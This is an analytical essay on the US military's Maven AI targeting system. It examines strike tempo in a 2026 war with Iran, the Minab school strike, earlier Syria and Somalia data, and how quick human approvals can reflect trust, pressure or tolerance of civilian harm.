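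The US military seldom discloses which strikes AI has helped to plan. In early 2024, however, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets that American aircraft hit in Iraq. She told Bloomberg that the military used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in these strikes, and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, identified the casualty as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

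These admissions do not establish that an AI error killed him. The algorithm may have correctly identified a military target near him, or people may have chosen the target without its help. To learn anything about the software from his death, investigators would have to know which target the weapon was aimed at, who or what had proposed it, and what was really there.

### Tempo in the war with Iran

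The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Centcom said that its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Trump administration put the total at 11,000 by 31 March, which works out to about 320 targets a day after the first day, roughly a third of the initial rate. Centcom's count had passed 12,000 by early April.

Centcom's commander and its spokesperson both said publicly that AI was helping and had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. They did not name the software, which Manson identifies as Maven Smart System. It uses both computer vision and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. She adds that the number of targets is not necessarily due to AI. The United States brought heavy firepower to the war, and its forces have also bombed quickly in wars without such software.

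Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar's company sells the product, so his figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, a person working 12 hours a day for those two weeks without a break would have had 10,080 minutes, or about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets.

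Five minutes may be enough to match a known target with a weapon, but not to find out whether a building has changed hands since an analyst last looked at it. Whether this matters depends on whether other people checked, before or afterwards, which Sankar's comparison does not cover.

These figures are good evidence of tempo but no evidence of accuracy, because the totals include any wrongly chosen buildings. They are also little evidence of trust, since officers who have to deliver 1,000 targets for the first day will use whatever software makes that possible, even if they doubt it.

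### The school in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Democracy Now! had earlier reported more than 170 deaths.

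There is strong public evidence that the site was a school. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. According to earlier news reports, a preliminary internal review had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation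 and has not released a report.

Most of what is known about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They told Bloomberg that the main military intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with many others, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

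The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left little time to review the list. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the mistake.

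Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

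If the officials are right, these staff made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. They assumed that Maven checked the data, which it apparently did not do. In Lee and See's terms, they were mistaken about its purpose. They could have made this mistake even if they knew how well Maven recognised vehicles and ranked targets, so testing it on those tasks would not have corrected them.

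Such a belief can weaken every later check. Suppose five people review a target in turn, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing that the entry is out of date if they look for this. The chance that at least one notices is about 97 per cent. If four of them assume the software has already checked and do not look, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The approval log would contain five signatures in both cases.

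None of this shows that an AI system chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and cites a March Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. It is unclear whether the site became a first-day target because an algorithm ranked it highly or because planners wanted to hit everything belonging to the Revolutionary Guard's navy.

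Outdated target records are dangerous even without AI, and NATO made this kind of mistake when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The opacity of a machine-learning model may not have been the problem here either, because the officials describe a wrong label and a correction stored in another system. An on-screen date showing when someone last confirmed that the site was military would probably have been more useful than any explanation of how an algorithm weighed its data.

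AI may still have contributed in two ways. It let a small staff prepare a long list very quickly, so fewer people spent less time on each site. It also gave some of them reason to believe the system had caught what they had no time to look for. The officials treat both as parts of a longer series of failures. They may have their own reasons for emphasising software, staff cuts or political pressure over the decisions of particular officers, so the full report could change how much each cause appears to have mattered.

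After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The staff's expectation may therefore be more reasonable now than it was in February. But the functions can compare only the records they can reach, so they will also miss an analyst's note in an unconnected system. Officers who have seen the functions catch several mistakes may be even less inclined to look for such a note themselves.

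Congress has begun to examine how such targets get approved. Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is a judgement of the risk and does not establish what happened at Minab.

### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

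Maven was in use years before these cases, though some of the details became public only in 2026. Drawing partly on Manson's book, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

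The vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press, according to the survivor, who gave his name as Barakat. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is accurate, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error lay in treating it as a threat. Shabibi does not report whether the software labelled it as one or the commander reached that conclusion himself. The commander had soldiers on the ground during a dangerous raid and probably had little time. A tool that finds more objects gives commanders more decisions of this kind to make, and it can increase civilian harm even if every detection is correct.

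A single case cannot show whether Maven made such outcomes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the same investigation, therefore looks at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars had counted alleged US strikes and civilian deaths there since 2007, so the two years before Maven's arrival could be compared with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The table shows deaths per strike, which is the number of civilians killed divided by the number of strikes.

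| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

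The rise in average deaths per strike is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With counts this small, chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two proportions. A few strikes that each killed many people could also account for much of the rise in the average.

Other changes came at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules requiring near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI.

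The comparison therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases. His conclusion is more modest than his headline may suggest, which is that he finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the same data cannot rule out these benefits. For example, if looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike and better detection prevented half of that increase, the totals would still have risen.

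A better comparison would be between strikes that Maven supported and strikes that it did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the US military can make this comparison, because the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified. Outsiders could at least compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months afterwards, although there may have been too few strikes before its arrival to learn much.

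Even the number of deaths is disputed. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars counted many times that number. The dispute also matters for trust inside the military, because a commander who judged Maven by the official record would have seen almost no civilian deaths before or after its arrival and would have had no reason to doubt the system.

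Manson's book also reports that, in early tests, the first Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia. They may not fit Somalia well, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

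Somalia was an attractive place to try the software because mistakes there carried less operational risk. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described it to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake "weren't as high". They were presumably lower for the US military and its reputation, since a missile is as dangerous to a farmer in Somalia as to a farmer anywhere else. Officers who reason this way can use software they know to be immature, without trusting it, if they expect its failures to have few consequences for them.

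### Telling trust from pressure and indifference

An approval after 20 seconds can therefore have at least three causes, all of which produce the same log entry. The best way to tell them apart would be to see what makes an officer take longer.

| Main reason for a quick approval | What should make the officer take longer |
|---|---|
| She believes the system is usually right | Learning that it has made serious mistakes |
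| She has orders or too many targets | A smaller quota, more staff or a duty to check |
| She or her superiors accept the likely harm | A stricter limit on civilian deaths |

The reasons can combine. An officer under pressure may persuade herself that the software is reliable because otherwise she would have to believe that she is approving attacks on innocent people. After a few weeks, she might sincerely tell a researcher that she trusts it. Her trust would then result from her reliance on the software, whereas most theories of trust in automation assume that trust comes first.

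The available reports rarely contain this kind of evidence, but they do contain hints. The officers in Gaza described a long list, unimportant targets and permission to skip the checks, which suggests pressure and tolerance of harm. At Centcom, the reported expectation that Maven would flag stale data was a genuine but mistaken belief about the software, and the deadline made relying on it more tempting.

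Reports can be convincing about orders and incentives, because many people receive the same order and several can confirm it. Spokespeople and companies also disclose tempo willingly, because they want to advertise speed. Calculating an error rate is harder, because it requires knowing how many targets a system nominated, how many the staff rejected, and what was really at each place the force attacked. Journalists are much less likely to hear about an empty warehouse that the software mislabelled, or a clinic that an alert reviewer removed from the list, than about a school with more than a hundred dead children.

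The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging how much human review mattered. If reviewers in Gaza rejected 30% of names, they were doing more than approving them automatically, even if they spent only 20 seconds on each. But if they rejected 0.1% while knowing that 10% were wrong, the claim that humans made the key decisions would mean little. An armed force could publish its rejection rate and median review time without revealing the location of any target.

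Either lazy reviewers or an excellent system could produce a low rejection rate. To tell which, the force could insert a few nominations that it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard that prevents any attack on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the commander learns that she cannot count on human review, whatever the reason for the reviewers' speed.

The remedy for too little checking depends on its cause. A reviewer who overestimates the software may become more careful if she learns its error rate or can open the source records. A reviewer with 300 more names to approve before midnight already knows that she is checking too little. She needs fewer names or more colleagues, and her superiors' permission to work slowly. If those superiors have decided that one mistake in ten is acceptable, the legal duty to verify targets is more relevant than any improvement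 to the display.

A new treaty may not fill this gap. In November 2026, states at a UN conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept, such a treaty would not cover target identification systems like Maven, because the UN definition of autonomous weapons includes only single systems that both select and strike targets. Existing law and each armed force's orders would still govern how carefully a person must examine a nomination before approving it.
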